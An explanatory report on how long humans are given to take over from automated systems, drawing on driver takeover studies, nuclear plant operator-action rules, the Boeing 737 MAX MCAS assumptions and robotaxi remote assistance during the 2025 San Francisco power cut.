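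Researchers can turn takeover quality into a time limit by first setting an acceptable crash rate. Li and colleagues (2021), whose experiment Liang and colleagues describe, gave drivers three, four, five or six seconds between taking over and reaching the obstacle. Four seconds was the shortest interval that met the crash rate they had set. This method is sounder than timing alone, although the limit depends on the crash rate researchers are willing to accept.

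### The British study of phones, magazines and popcorn

The Department for Transport wanted to know what people could safely do in a self-driving car and still take over within ten seconds. Lacuna, a research agency, ran the experiment with University College London and Loughborough University. They recruited 97 people and analysed results from 87, of whom 63 used a simulator in London and 24 one in Loughborough.

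Each person did eight drives, which began with two to four minutes of automated driving. On two of the drives they had nothing to do. On the others they played Tetris on a handheld phone, watched a film on a phone in a dashboard cradle, read a magazine, did a word search or sudoku, sipped water, or pretended to eat popcorn by moving cotton balls from a bag to a cup strapped to their chest.

The researchers used two non-emergency situations. In one, the car was travelling at 68 mph when a roadworks sign appeared, and the driver needed to take over and slow down. In the other, the car was moving at 37 mph in congestion that then cleared, so the driver needed to take over and speed up. A beep and a written message signalled when to take control, which the researchers had asked drivers to do "as soon as you feel ready and safe". Drivers had up to 30 seconds to take over and did not know about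 the ten-second rule. Afterwards they drove manually for 30 seconds.

In London, people took control by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel more than 5 degrees. In Loughborough, people had to say "Ready to drive", and a researcher then pressed a button to give them control. The two sets of times therefore have different endpoints.

| Activity | Mean takeover time, London | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Fully stopped the activity, London | Fully stopped the activity, Loughborough |
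|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game on handheld phone | 4.58 s | 5.25 s | 12% | 83% |
| Film on mounted phone | 4.28 s | 4.57 s | 16% | 44% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.43 s | 4.67 s | 80% | 83% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s | 4.50 s | 90% | 96% |
| "Popcorn" | 4.02 s | 4.59 s | 81% | 79% |
| Water | 3.11 s | 3.87 s | 88% | 88% |
| Nothing, congestion | 3.08 s | 3.24 s | – | – |
| Nothing, roadworks | 3.12 s | 3.58 s | – | – |

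In the report, the handheld phone had the slowest mean takeover time at both sites, not far from the 4.3 seconds that Zhang and colleagues' model predicts, and the mounted phone was about level with the magazine. These averages do not support the summary's claim that phone users took over sooner, which it explains by saying that they often didn't stop what they were doing.

The second half is well supported, at least in London. Many people started driving with the film still running. Others put the phone on the passenger seat but couldn't turn the game off, and kept glancing at it or reaching for it while the music played.

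The large gap between the sites for the handheld phone may have arisen because people in Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive", which may have prompted them to put the phone down properly first. If so, a spoken confirmation could make handoffs safer but a fraction of a second slower. This is only a possibility, because the Loughborough site had just 24 people and the study wasn't designed to test the idea.

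Individual times ranged from 0.70 seconds, after drinking water, to 24.40 seconds, after reading a magazine. For the handheld phone in London, the standard deviation was 3.18 seconds. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, the mean and standard deviation imply that about 6 per cent of people, or roughly four out of 63, took longer than ten seconds. The same calculation gives a median of 3.76 seconds, close to the measured 3.74, so the assumption seems reasonable. The long times tended to come from the same people across activities.

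The researchers concluded that this variation raises concerns about the ten-second period. Those concerns are fair, but the slow drivers had little reason to hurry. The roadworks were 30 seconds away, and some people used the time to put the lid back on a pen. An approved car would also have strengthened its warning within four seconds. The study shows that some people take more than ten seconds when they are free to choose, but it doesn't show how many would take that long if the warning grew stronger.

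Other researchers also disagree about whether ten seconds is enough. Hua and colleagues cite Heinrich and colleagues (2025), who found it adequate for a simple blockage in the road, and Kuehn and colleagues (2017), who argued that it may be too short for someone reading or using a tablet.

One worrying British result on takeover quality was how little people used their mirrors. During the handoff and the 30 seconds of manual driving, they looked at the rear-view mirror for an average of a quarter of a second, and five people never looked in a mirror on any drive. Drivers did look at the dashboard display, which told them only to take control. The researchers suggested that the display also give the reason for the request, and that drivers need explicit instructions to put other things away and check around them before taking over.

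The driving measures are harder to interpret. In the roadworks drives, the researchers timed how long people took to slow to 60 mph once they were close enough to read a 50 mph sign. The averages for every activity were between 14 and 19 seconds in London and below 5 seconds in Loughborough. London participants with nothing to do took 18.9 seconds, longer than every other group except the handheld phone users, and they swerved in about half their drives. Since they had no activity to distract them, the most likely cause is something about the simulator.

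### From the simulator to the road

Two simulators showing much the same motorway gave very different results for driving after a takeover, so the results can't both match driving on a real road. Takeover times differed much less between the sites, by at most 0.8 seconds for any activity. Simulators may therefore be a better guide to when people take control than to how well they drive afterwards.

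Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. They found no significant effect of a simulator's realism on takeover time, which offers some reassurance that simulator results apply to real cars, but they put real cars in the same category as simulators on moving platforms. They suggest that people in a simulator may feel little danger and so take their time, in which case real takeovers would be faster.

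Some road data show faster takeovers than simulator studies do. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's 2.72. However, the people in these cars were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast an ordinary driver who is reading would take over. The Department for Transport report also cites an average of about three seconds on real roads from Eriksson and Stanton, which is close to a typical simulator result.

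A stronger argument for simulators is that their results repeat. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) derived formulas from 753 simulated takeovers and tested them on another 729 from five experiments, mostly by unrelated researchers. The formulas accurately predicted takeover time and the probability of a crash, so the main effects are unlikely to be peculiar to one laboratory. Lead time, traffic density and repetition mattered most. All the data came from simulators, however, so any error simulators share would have gone unnoticed. The direction of an effect, such as a handheld phone slowing people down, is more likely to carry over to the road than its exact size in seconds.

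Practice probably makes the published times too short. Most of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis tested each person under several conditions, and people were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. The British volunteers took over eight times in one session. Someone who has just bought a car has had no practice when the first request comes. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that training drivers may do more good than inventing new kinds of warning.

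Volunteers are also more alert than some real users will be. Hua and colleagues list sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence among the documented kinds of misuse. The laboratory figure for closed eyes, an extra 1.19 seconds, is unlikely to apply to someone woken from deep sleep. Giving people something to do may reduce drowsiness. Miller and colleagues (2015) saw signs of it in 6 per cent of people who were watching videos or reading, against 27 per cent of those supervising the automation. The car's monitoring and fallback have to handle a driver who stays asleep, however long the lead time.

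Long absorption in another activity is a more common problem, and drives of two to four minutes can't reproduce it. The RAC Foundation's *The future of autonomous driving requires support for driver* describes a University of Nottingham study in which 49 people made a simulated commute on five days in a row, with the car driving itself for 20 minutes each time. Burnett and colleagues (2019), who ran the study, gave participants 60 seconds' notice to prepare to take over. Many used the minute to finish what they were doing, and then swerved and varied their speed in the first ten seconds of manual driving. Extending the legal ten seconds would therefore not be enough unless drivers also knew what to do with the extra time.

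Small samples are the hardest limitation to overcome. Many of the experiments had about 20 participants. If one driver in a hundred is dangerously slow, a group of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of including no such driver (0.99 to the 20th power). Pooling studies helps somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more in conditions with longer average times, so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are. But they say their analysis can't be used to recommend a safe lead time, since accidents may come from very rare delays. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one driver in a hundred would miss a time limit, researchers would have to test 299 people and see none of them miss it. For one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 people, two-thirds of all the participants in the 129 studies.

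## Time allowed to operators in nuclear plants and in the Boeing 737 MAX

A nuclear plant has too few operating crews to test a time limit on hundreds of them, so the American regulator expects the plant to time one crew under realistic conditions and then show that there is time to spare.

Boeing also relied on people acting in time when it designed the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down by mistake. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The company took that figure from official guidance and never tested it under the conditions pilots later faced. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

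### When an operator's action counts

To show that a plant would survive an accident, engineers may rely on automatic systems, physical barriers or people. They call relying on a person's action "crediting" it. Under the fire guide from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), engineers should credit an action only if the time required, plus a margin, fits within the time available.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began looking for a general time criterion in 1978. Its *Item B-17* describes plants that already depended on operators to respond to certain disturbances. In some, operators had to switch the emergency cooling from one mode to another by hand after a pipe broke, and the size of the break determined how quickly they had to do it.

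The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, wrote a standard for such cases, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its 1984 edition gave designers simple timing rules for deciding whether an operator could start a safety system or it had to start by itself, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The next edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), specified the times an action had to meet to receive credit. The society made these times deliberately generous and expected real operators to be faster. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate a time limit and monitor it afterwards.

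British guidance is more cautious about relying on people early in an accident. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, written for nuclear inspectors, recommends that safety systems keep a facility within its limits for about 30 minutes without an operator having to start, adjust or disable them.

Operators in a new control room may have to do several things at once, so timing individual actions is not enough. The NRC's reviewers therefore use its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), under which plant staff work through events in a simulator. The designers must show that the crew can finish its tasks in time, understand what is happening and cope with the workload. They must show this for a normal shift, the smallest permitted shift and a change of shift. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), written for the NRC, sets out the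 method behind these tests.

The fire guide, NUREG-1852, was written because plants had started relying on people without permission. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables for both the equipment needed for a safe shutdown and its backup. The commission responded in 1980 with rules for separating the two. A plant could use a wall that would withstand fire for three hours. If it added fire detectors and automatic extinguishing, it could instead use a one-hour wall or 20 feet of space with nothing combustible in it.

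In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material called Thermo-Lag turned out not to last as long as it should. Inspectors later found that some plants had not replaced it and were relying on staff to go and operate the equipment by hand. An industry representative told the commission in 2002 that such arrangements were widespread. The nuclear industry had therefore made a similar assumption to Boeing's, and the 2007 guide sets out what a plant must demonstrate before the commission will accept that assumption.

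### One demonstration from start to finish

Suppose a fire damages a cable, causing a valve to close and cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor. An operator has to walk to the valve and open it by hand. The times in this example are assumed, but the steps follow the guide.

Engineers first calculate how long the plant can go without the water, say 40 minutes. The fire could close the valve at any moment, and the loss is usually more serious early on, before the reactor has cooled. The engineers must therefore assume the valve closes when that would leave the operator the least time. They could also plan for staff to secure the valve as soon as a fire is confirmed, without waiting for the valve to close. This saves diagnosis time, but the fire may reach the cable first, so the plan has to include time to reopen the valve.

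Staff then walk the route and talk through the job to check that the operator can get through the doors, reach the valve and contact the control room by radio. The operator can't be a member of the fire brigade on the same shift, since both jobs would be needed at the same time. If smoke could seriously affect visibility, the action should generally receive no credit, even if someone can do it quickly in clear air.

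In the timed run, the control room crew see the alarms and gauge readings that the fire would produce and have to work out what is wrong. They summon the operator from their usual place of work, and may have to wait for the operator to finish another task. The operator collects the procedure and any tools, puts on breathing apparatus if the fire would require it, goes to the valve, opens it and reports back. If the plant's valves tend to be stiff, nobody is allowed to loosen this one beforehand. In this example, the crew take 6 minutes to diagnose the problem and the operator takes another 10 to open the valve, for a total of 16 minutes.

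The plant then adds time for conditions the run could not reproduce. It might allow 3 minutes for a jammed door or a faulty radio, 4 for a detour around fire hoses and water on the floor, and 5 for a crew that is slower or more frightened. The total is now 28 minutes, which leaves 12 to spare. Using the commission's illustrative factor of two instead gives 32 minutes, so the action would still pass.

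The factor of two came from a panel of experts who met in April and May 2004, not from measurements of crews in real fires. Whether it is enough depends on how much crews' times vary. If the times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 16 minutes, doubling the median covers 99 per cent of crews only if about two-thirds of them finish between 12 and 22 minutes. The crew the plant chooses to time may also not be typical. If that crew took 12 minutes and the plant allowed 24, about 9 per cent of crews would be too slow.

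Finally, the plant has to keep checking these actions. Simple ones need only regular practice, but crews should repeat the full demonstration for complicated ones, such as those involving many alarms, an ambiguous situation or delicate work under time pressure. Repetition also reveals changes to the plant, such as a new locked door on the route. The commission accepts that it may be impractical for every crew to repeat the demonstration within a year, so perhaps only one crew will do so in each training cycle.

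A plant that fails the demonstration can station tools beside the valve, find a quicker route or assign more people, and try again. It can also argue that its calculation of the time available was too pessimistic. That argument is reasonable if the engineers can show by how much, but it is also tempting to a plant that has just missed its target. If none of these options works, the plant has to install physical protection after all.

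### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS was active when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

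MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a single faulty sensor could set it off in normal flight. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the false reading continued, MCAS would start again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches, and then they had to turn a wheel by hand to adjust the stabiliser.

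In this handoff, the pilots had to stop MCAS themselves. The aircraft had no signal that MCAS was operating and no fallback if they failed to stop it.

Boeing first limited each MCAS movement to 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more movement at low speed. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, gives the stabiliser's full nose-down travel as 4.2 degrees, so two 2.5-degree movements without correction were enough to reach the end of it. At its normal rate of 0.81 degrees in three seconds, MCAS took a little over nine seconds to move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees.

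The time available therefore depended on what the pilots did while they worked out the problem. If they pressed the trim switches only briefly after the first movement, the stabiliser could reach its limit after about 16 seconds of movement and a five-second pause. If they undid each movement completely, they could keep flying for much longer.

### Where the three seconds came from

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reviewed Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise a false movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also expected them to adjust the trim immediately to relieve any heavy force on the control column, and to follow memorised emergency procedures. Boeing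 used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with rules and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator.

The NTSB's account does not define "immediate" in seconds. According to KNKT, Boeing followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. ThePrint reported the assumption as one second to recognise a failure and three more to react.

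FAA guidance on autopilots, which KNKT also describes, uses three seconds differently. When a failure is tested in the climb or cruise, the guidance allows at least one second for recognition, and the pilot should then wait *at least* three seconds before starting to recover. The delay is meant to show that the aircraft can tolerate a pilot who is slow to react. Three seconds can be a sensible minimum delay for a design to withstand, but it can be dangerous to assume, as Boeing's assessment did, that pilots will take no longer.

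The assumption also affected how closely Boeing examined the software. Because it expected pilots to respond in time, Boeing classified a false activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure did not require the detailed analyses that trace how individual faults lead to an accident. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have identified the danger of relying on a single sensor.

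A major failure was also allowed to be more frequent, at up to one in 100,000 flight hours, compared with one in 10 million for a hazardous failure. KNKT estimated that the sensor on the MAX failed about once in a million hours, which meets the limit for a major failure but not for a hazardous one. This estimate is based on very few flight hours. Across the whole 737 fleet, the stall warning activated 25 times in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of sensor failures. That is roughly one activation in 10 million hours, so even on this longer record a single sensor would have been close to the hazardous limit.

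### The alarms missing from the simulator

Boeing assessed the failure with pilots in a flight simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the control column grow heavier and notice the nose drop.

The engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off other alerts at the same time. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also triggered the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts, which show that the captain's and first officer's instruments give different speeds and altitudes. The Ethiopian crew also received a general warning called Master Caution. NTSB investigators found that neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment had considered how these alerts together would affect the pilots.

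An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped the Lion Air pilots, but it did not work on their aircraft. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reported that a software bug had disabled the alert on any MAX without a separate optional feature, which Lion Air had not bought.

Accounts differ on how far the stabiliser moved in the tests. Boeing told the NTSB that it simulated movement up to MCAS's maximum and reassessed the hazard in the simulator after extending MCAS to lower speeds. KNKT found that the simulations covered the original 0.6 degrees but not 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would undo each movement.

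### How the pilots responded

The faulty sensor first triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. The crew pulled back on the control column within two to three seconds, but they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and use the cutout switches. MCAS activated 12 times in that period. The crew landed safely, but they had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, which an ordinary crew would lack. He warned the captain that the aircraft was diving.

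The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used electric trim. At the second activation, he took eight seconds to use it. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the last six minutes. The captain mostly countered it with trim, but after he handed control to the first officer, the trim inputs were too small. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit in the regulations. The crew could not hold their altitude, and all 189 people on board died in the crash.

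The Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same problem on 10 March 2019. By then, the FAA had told pilots how to respond to false MCAS activations. The first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain partly corrected it about three seconds after it ended. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling hard on the column. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

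Both Lion Air crews responded within the assumed three seconds, if pulling on the control column counts as a response. But pulling only held the nose up temporarily. To bring the aircraft under control, the pilots had to trim it fully or cut off power to the stabiliser. Their first movement came much sooner than effective action, as it does with drivers who grab the wheel before they understand the traffic.

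The need for the procedure was also harder to recognise than Boeing expected. The procedure was meant for a stabiliser that keeps moving, but MCAS moved it intermittently and stopped whenever the pilots used electric trim. Pulling back on the column would normally have interrupted a nose-down movement, but Boeing had designed the aircraft so that this did not work while MCAS was operating. The rattle of the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had agreed.

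### What changed after the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that expanded the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It described what a false sensor reading might do and instructed pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft with an emergency order (FAA, 2021).

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*. Pilots can also overcome its movement by pulling on the column. These changes probably improve safety more than faster pilot reactions would, because they give the crew much longer to work out what is wrong.

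In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations about the method of assessment. Its chairman said in a statement that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The board asked the FAA to make Boeing consider every alert that could accompany such a failure, and to require the same for all other American-certified airliners. It also called for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, which the FAA would write into its rules, and for cockpit systems that show pilots what to do first.

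The board cannot make rules. KNKT separately recommended that the FAA and other countries' regulators review their assumptions about how crews behave. Part of the problem was already well known. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory. In 2009, an Air France crew did not connect a series of failure messages with the right procedure, and their Airbus crashed in the Atlantic.

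### Would the nuclear method have caught the error?

A nuclear-style demonstration would probably have exposed the problem, because an ordinary airline crew would have had to work out what was happening, starting from the faulty sensor and with every resulting alarm sounding. The margin alone would not have been enough. It would have doubled the three seconds to six, but the captains took eight seconds or more to use electric trim in the early activations, and the only crew to land safely took 220 seconds to find the right procedure.

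KNKT noted that test pilots demonstrated compliance with the safety rules, and that they usually have exceptional skill and know the aircraft better than most pilots. Test pilots learn to imitate an average crew, but these pilots faced the fault without its accompanying alarms, so they had less to think about than the crews who later encountered it. The FAA did use airline pilots when it decided how much training the MAX required.

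In both industries, the company does most of the work and the regulator checks it. A nuclear plant runs its own demonstration but has to submit the analysis to the commission, and inspectors can ask to see the action repeated. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do many certification tasks on its behalf. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the increase to 2.5 degrees but did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known that the assumption now applied to a much larger movement.

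The nuclear method would be hard to copy elsewhere. Its operators are trained, qualified staff who practise particular actions, unlike someone who has just bought a self-driving car. A plant must also have enough of them on every shift, with no conflicting duties during a fire. The method also requires considerable paperwork. The ninth revision of one plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment and estimates of how quickly smoke detectors respond.

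Serious fires are rare, so plants also have few real cases to check their margins against. The method works best when there is plenty of time, whereas the MAX pilots could have less than half a minute. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a simple analysis to be enough for an easy action with several hours available, but warns that its criteria may not work at all for a complicated one with tens of minutes at most.

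## Robotaxis that stop and call remote staff

A robotaxi company shares a small remote staff among a large fleet of driverless taxis, whereas a nuclear plant has to keep enough operators on every shift for the operator actions it relies on. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any one time for more than 3,000 cars in six American cities, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. That is enough only if few cars need a person at the same time.

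### What happens when a car sends a request

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, answered Senator Markey's inquiry in writing, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which build or operate self-driving passenger vehicles.

A car sends a request when its software can't interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, with enough confidence. Waymo's cars sometimes send one as an extra check even when they could proceed. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent with the right certification. The easiest requests involve checking whether the car is empty or clean, and harder ones involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. After answering, the agent returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which can come from any car.

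A robotaxi that calls remote staff hands over only a decision. The car keeps steering and braking, and its software can reject the remote agent's advice, whereas a driver who takes over on the motorway takes the wheel. The takeover therefore occurs when the agent's answer takes effect.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes the same distinction in its 2026 rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A "remote assistant" gives a car information, advice or a new goal, while a "remote driver" steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and needs a state permit.

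Tesla's staff can do both. As a last resort, they may drive a stationary car away at up to 10 mph instead of waiting for someone to come and move it. Waymo has a tool that prompts a car stopped beside a hard shoulder to move onto it at 2 mph, but by February 2026 its staff had used it only in training.

Cars behave differently while they wait, depending on the company and the situation. According to Waymo's letter, its cars keep making driving decisions and resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. A Motional car typically stops or slows to a crawl, proposes a plan and waits for an agent to approve it or suggest another. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

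Better software can greatly reduce one type of request. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6 per cent, because the cars have become better at changing lanes around these obstacles.

### What the companies disclosed about delay

The senator asked for the average and worst-case time from a car's request until a person starts to deal with it. No company gave a worst case for that wait in its letter. Waymo said the average exchange takes a "matter of seconds", and the other companies gave only their network delay or nothing. The table combines the letters with follow-up answers from the Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

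| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
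| Zoox | United States | at worst 333 ms |

All seven refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret but said that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved.

In its questions to the companies, the Office of Senator Markey cited research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds impaired remote driving. A delay that long is a serious problem for someone steering remotely but matters much less for someone giving advice. According to the office's report, no research or federal standard has identified what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

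An agent also needs time to understand a new scene. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy in placing the vehicles levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds of video. Answering a yes-or-no question about a traffic light should take less time, and planning a path through a blocked street may take more. Waymo's longer network delay adds only about half a second for the round trip. Senator Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for network delay, staff location, qualifications and reporting. A limit on network delay alone would not cover the two stages likely to take longest, waiting for a free agent and understanding the scene.

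A quick answer can also be wrong. In a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, the power failed across nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were affected at one point. Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

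Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then goes in turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars occasionally sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was right to go, and the power cut caused a spike in these requests. The agents fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

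Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. The cars detected the dark signals, halted and sent their requests as intended, but the handoffs failed when the cars had to wait for a free agent.

As the power cut went on, city officials urged residents to keep off the streets. Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars sent, how many cars stopped in traffic or how long the slowest answer took, so nobody outside the company can estimate the handoff latency.

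Waymo then began updating its whole fleet to receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate with the mayor's office and update the emergency-crew training that more than 25,000 people had already taken.

### Why the requests arrived together

On a normal day, a car stuck behind a delivery van in Phoenix has no effect on whether another car needs help in San Francisco. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1 per cent chance of needing an agent at any given moment, independently of the others. On average, 30 cars need one, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 (the square root of 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). A staff of 70 agents is more than seven standard deviations above that average, so it should almost never be too small.

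Suppose a power cut affects 600 of those cars and one in five of them needs an agent at the same time. That makes 120 requests, plus about 24 from the rest of the fleet, which is twice as many as the staff can handle at one time. If this lasted ten hours, it would raise the year's average only from 30 to about 30.1, so a company that planned its staffing from averages would barely notice the problem.

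Waymo plans its staffing from the number of requests by city and time of day and from the mileage it expects. This should work for a Friday evening rush, but power cuts are harder to predict. The cars' ability to resolve most requests themselves may also help less in a power cut, because waiting won't fix a dark traffic light the way it clears a stopped delivery van.

Waymo's own count suggests that something besides simultaneous requests at dark signals added to the load. Even if all 7,000 crossings had led to a request, spreading them over eight hours would give about 15 a minute, while 70 agents who each took 30 seconds could answer 140 a minute. The gap is wide enough to suggest another cause even though the eight hours and the 30 seconds are assumptions, and Waymo may have had fewer agents on duty in December, or fewer with the right certification.

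The most likely candidate is the traffic jam itself. A car that waits too long at a junction blocks the cars behind it, and any robotaxis among them may send their own requests, which are probably harder to answer. If each request leads to an average of *r* more, each original request results in a total of 1/(1 − *r*) requests, including itself. The load doubles when *r* is 0.5 and is ten times as large when *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the backlog keeps growing until somebody takes cars off the road, as Waymo eventually did.

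Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis in that Saturday's pictures were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first. This is difficult when the software and the remote staff handle each car separately, because an agent who gives one car a good path may send it up behind another blocked car.

Hiring enough agents for the worst day would be expensive, since most would be idle for the rest of the year. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are in real time and, if they are stretched, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet also limits the jam if the company does it early, because cars already on the road still have to finish their journeys or find somewhere to stop.

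Waymo's update addresses the cause of the problem and will probably help more during power cuts than extra staff would, but it does little for emergencies that raise different questions. After an earthquake, cars might encounter rubble, closed bridges and people directing traffic by hand, possibly while the mobile network is failing. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

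Part of that proof would be fairly easy to get. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events, so it could send them several hundred recorded requests within a few minutes and time the answers, without blocking any streets. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and spent several days watching training and daily operations at one site. Waymo doesn't mention any test of a surge in requests in its description of the audit. California's new rules require companies to explain how they test their plans for incidents, and give simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples.

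### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California's time limits come from a 2024 law, AB 1777, which added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code. The California DMV wrote them into the rules it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The limits took effect on 1 July 2026. They are the same in the adopted rules and in the text of the law on FindLaw.

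| What starts the clock | Limit | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency official phones the company's dedicated line | 30 seconds | A remote staff member with knowledge of the car's situation picks up |
| An official near the car uses its two-way voice link | 30 seconds | The official reaches such a person |
| An official sends a message closing an area | 2 minutes | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area |
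| A car sends its own request for help | none | – |
| A stopped car needs someone to come and move it | none | – |

The two-minute limit therefore applies to sending the direction, not to clearing the area. According to the DMV's announcement, cars inside must leave and no more may enter, but neither the law nor the rules set a deadline for the last car to leave. A car stuck in a jam could take 20 minutes to get out even if the company sent its direction on time.

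The 30-second limit also covers only the wait for an answer. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs, but no limit applies to how long this takes. A firefighter could get an answer after 20 seconds, and the car might still not have moved ten minutes later.

The limits also did not address what went wrong in the power cut, when cars were waiting for staff. The California DMV requires a company only to describe how it assigns requests from cars and how it decides how many agents to have available. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirement to commercial fleets. A citywide emergency would also make the 30-second limit harder to meet, because the same event that stops the cars leads firefighters and police officers to call about them. Waymo has a separate American team for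 emergencies, which should help if it is large enough.

### How California checks the limits

The DMV relies mostly on companies to certify that they meet the limits. A company does this when it applies for a driverless testing permit or a renewal, and the law forbids the DMV to renew or expand a permit without a certificate of full compliance. The rules don't require the company to report how quickly it answered actual calls.

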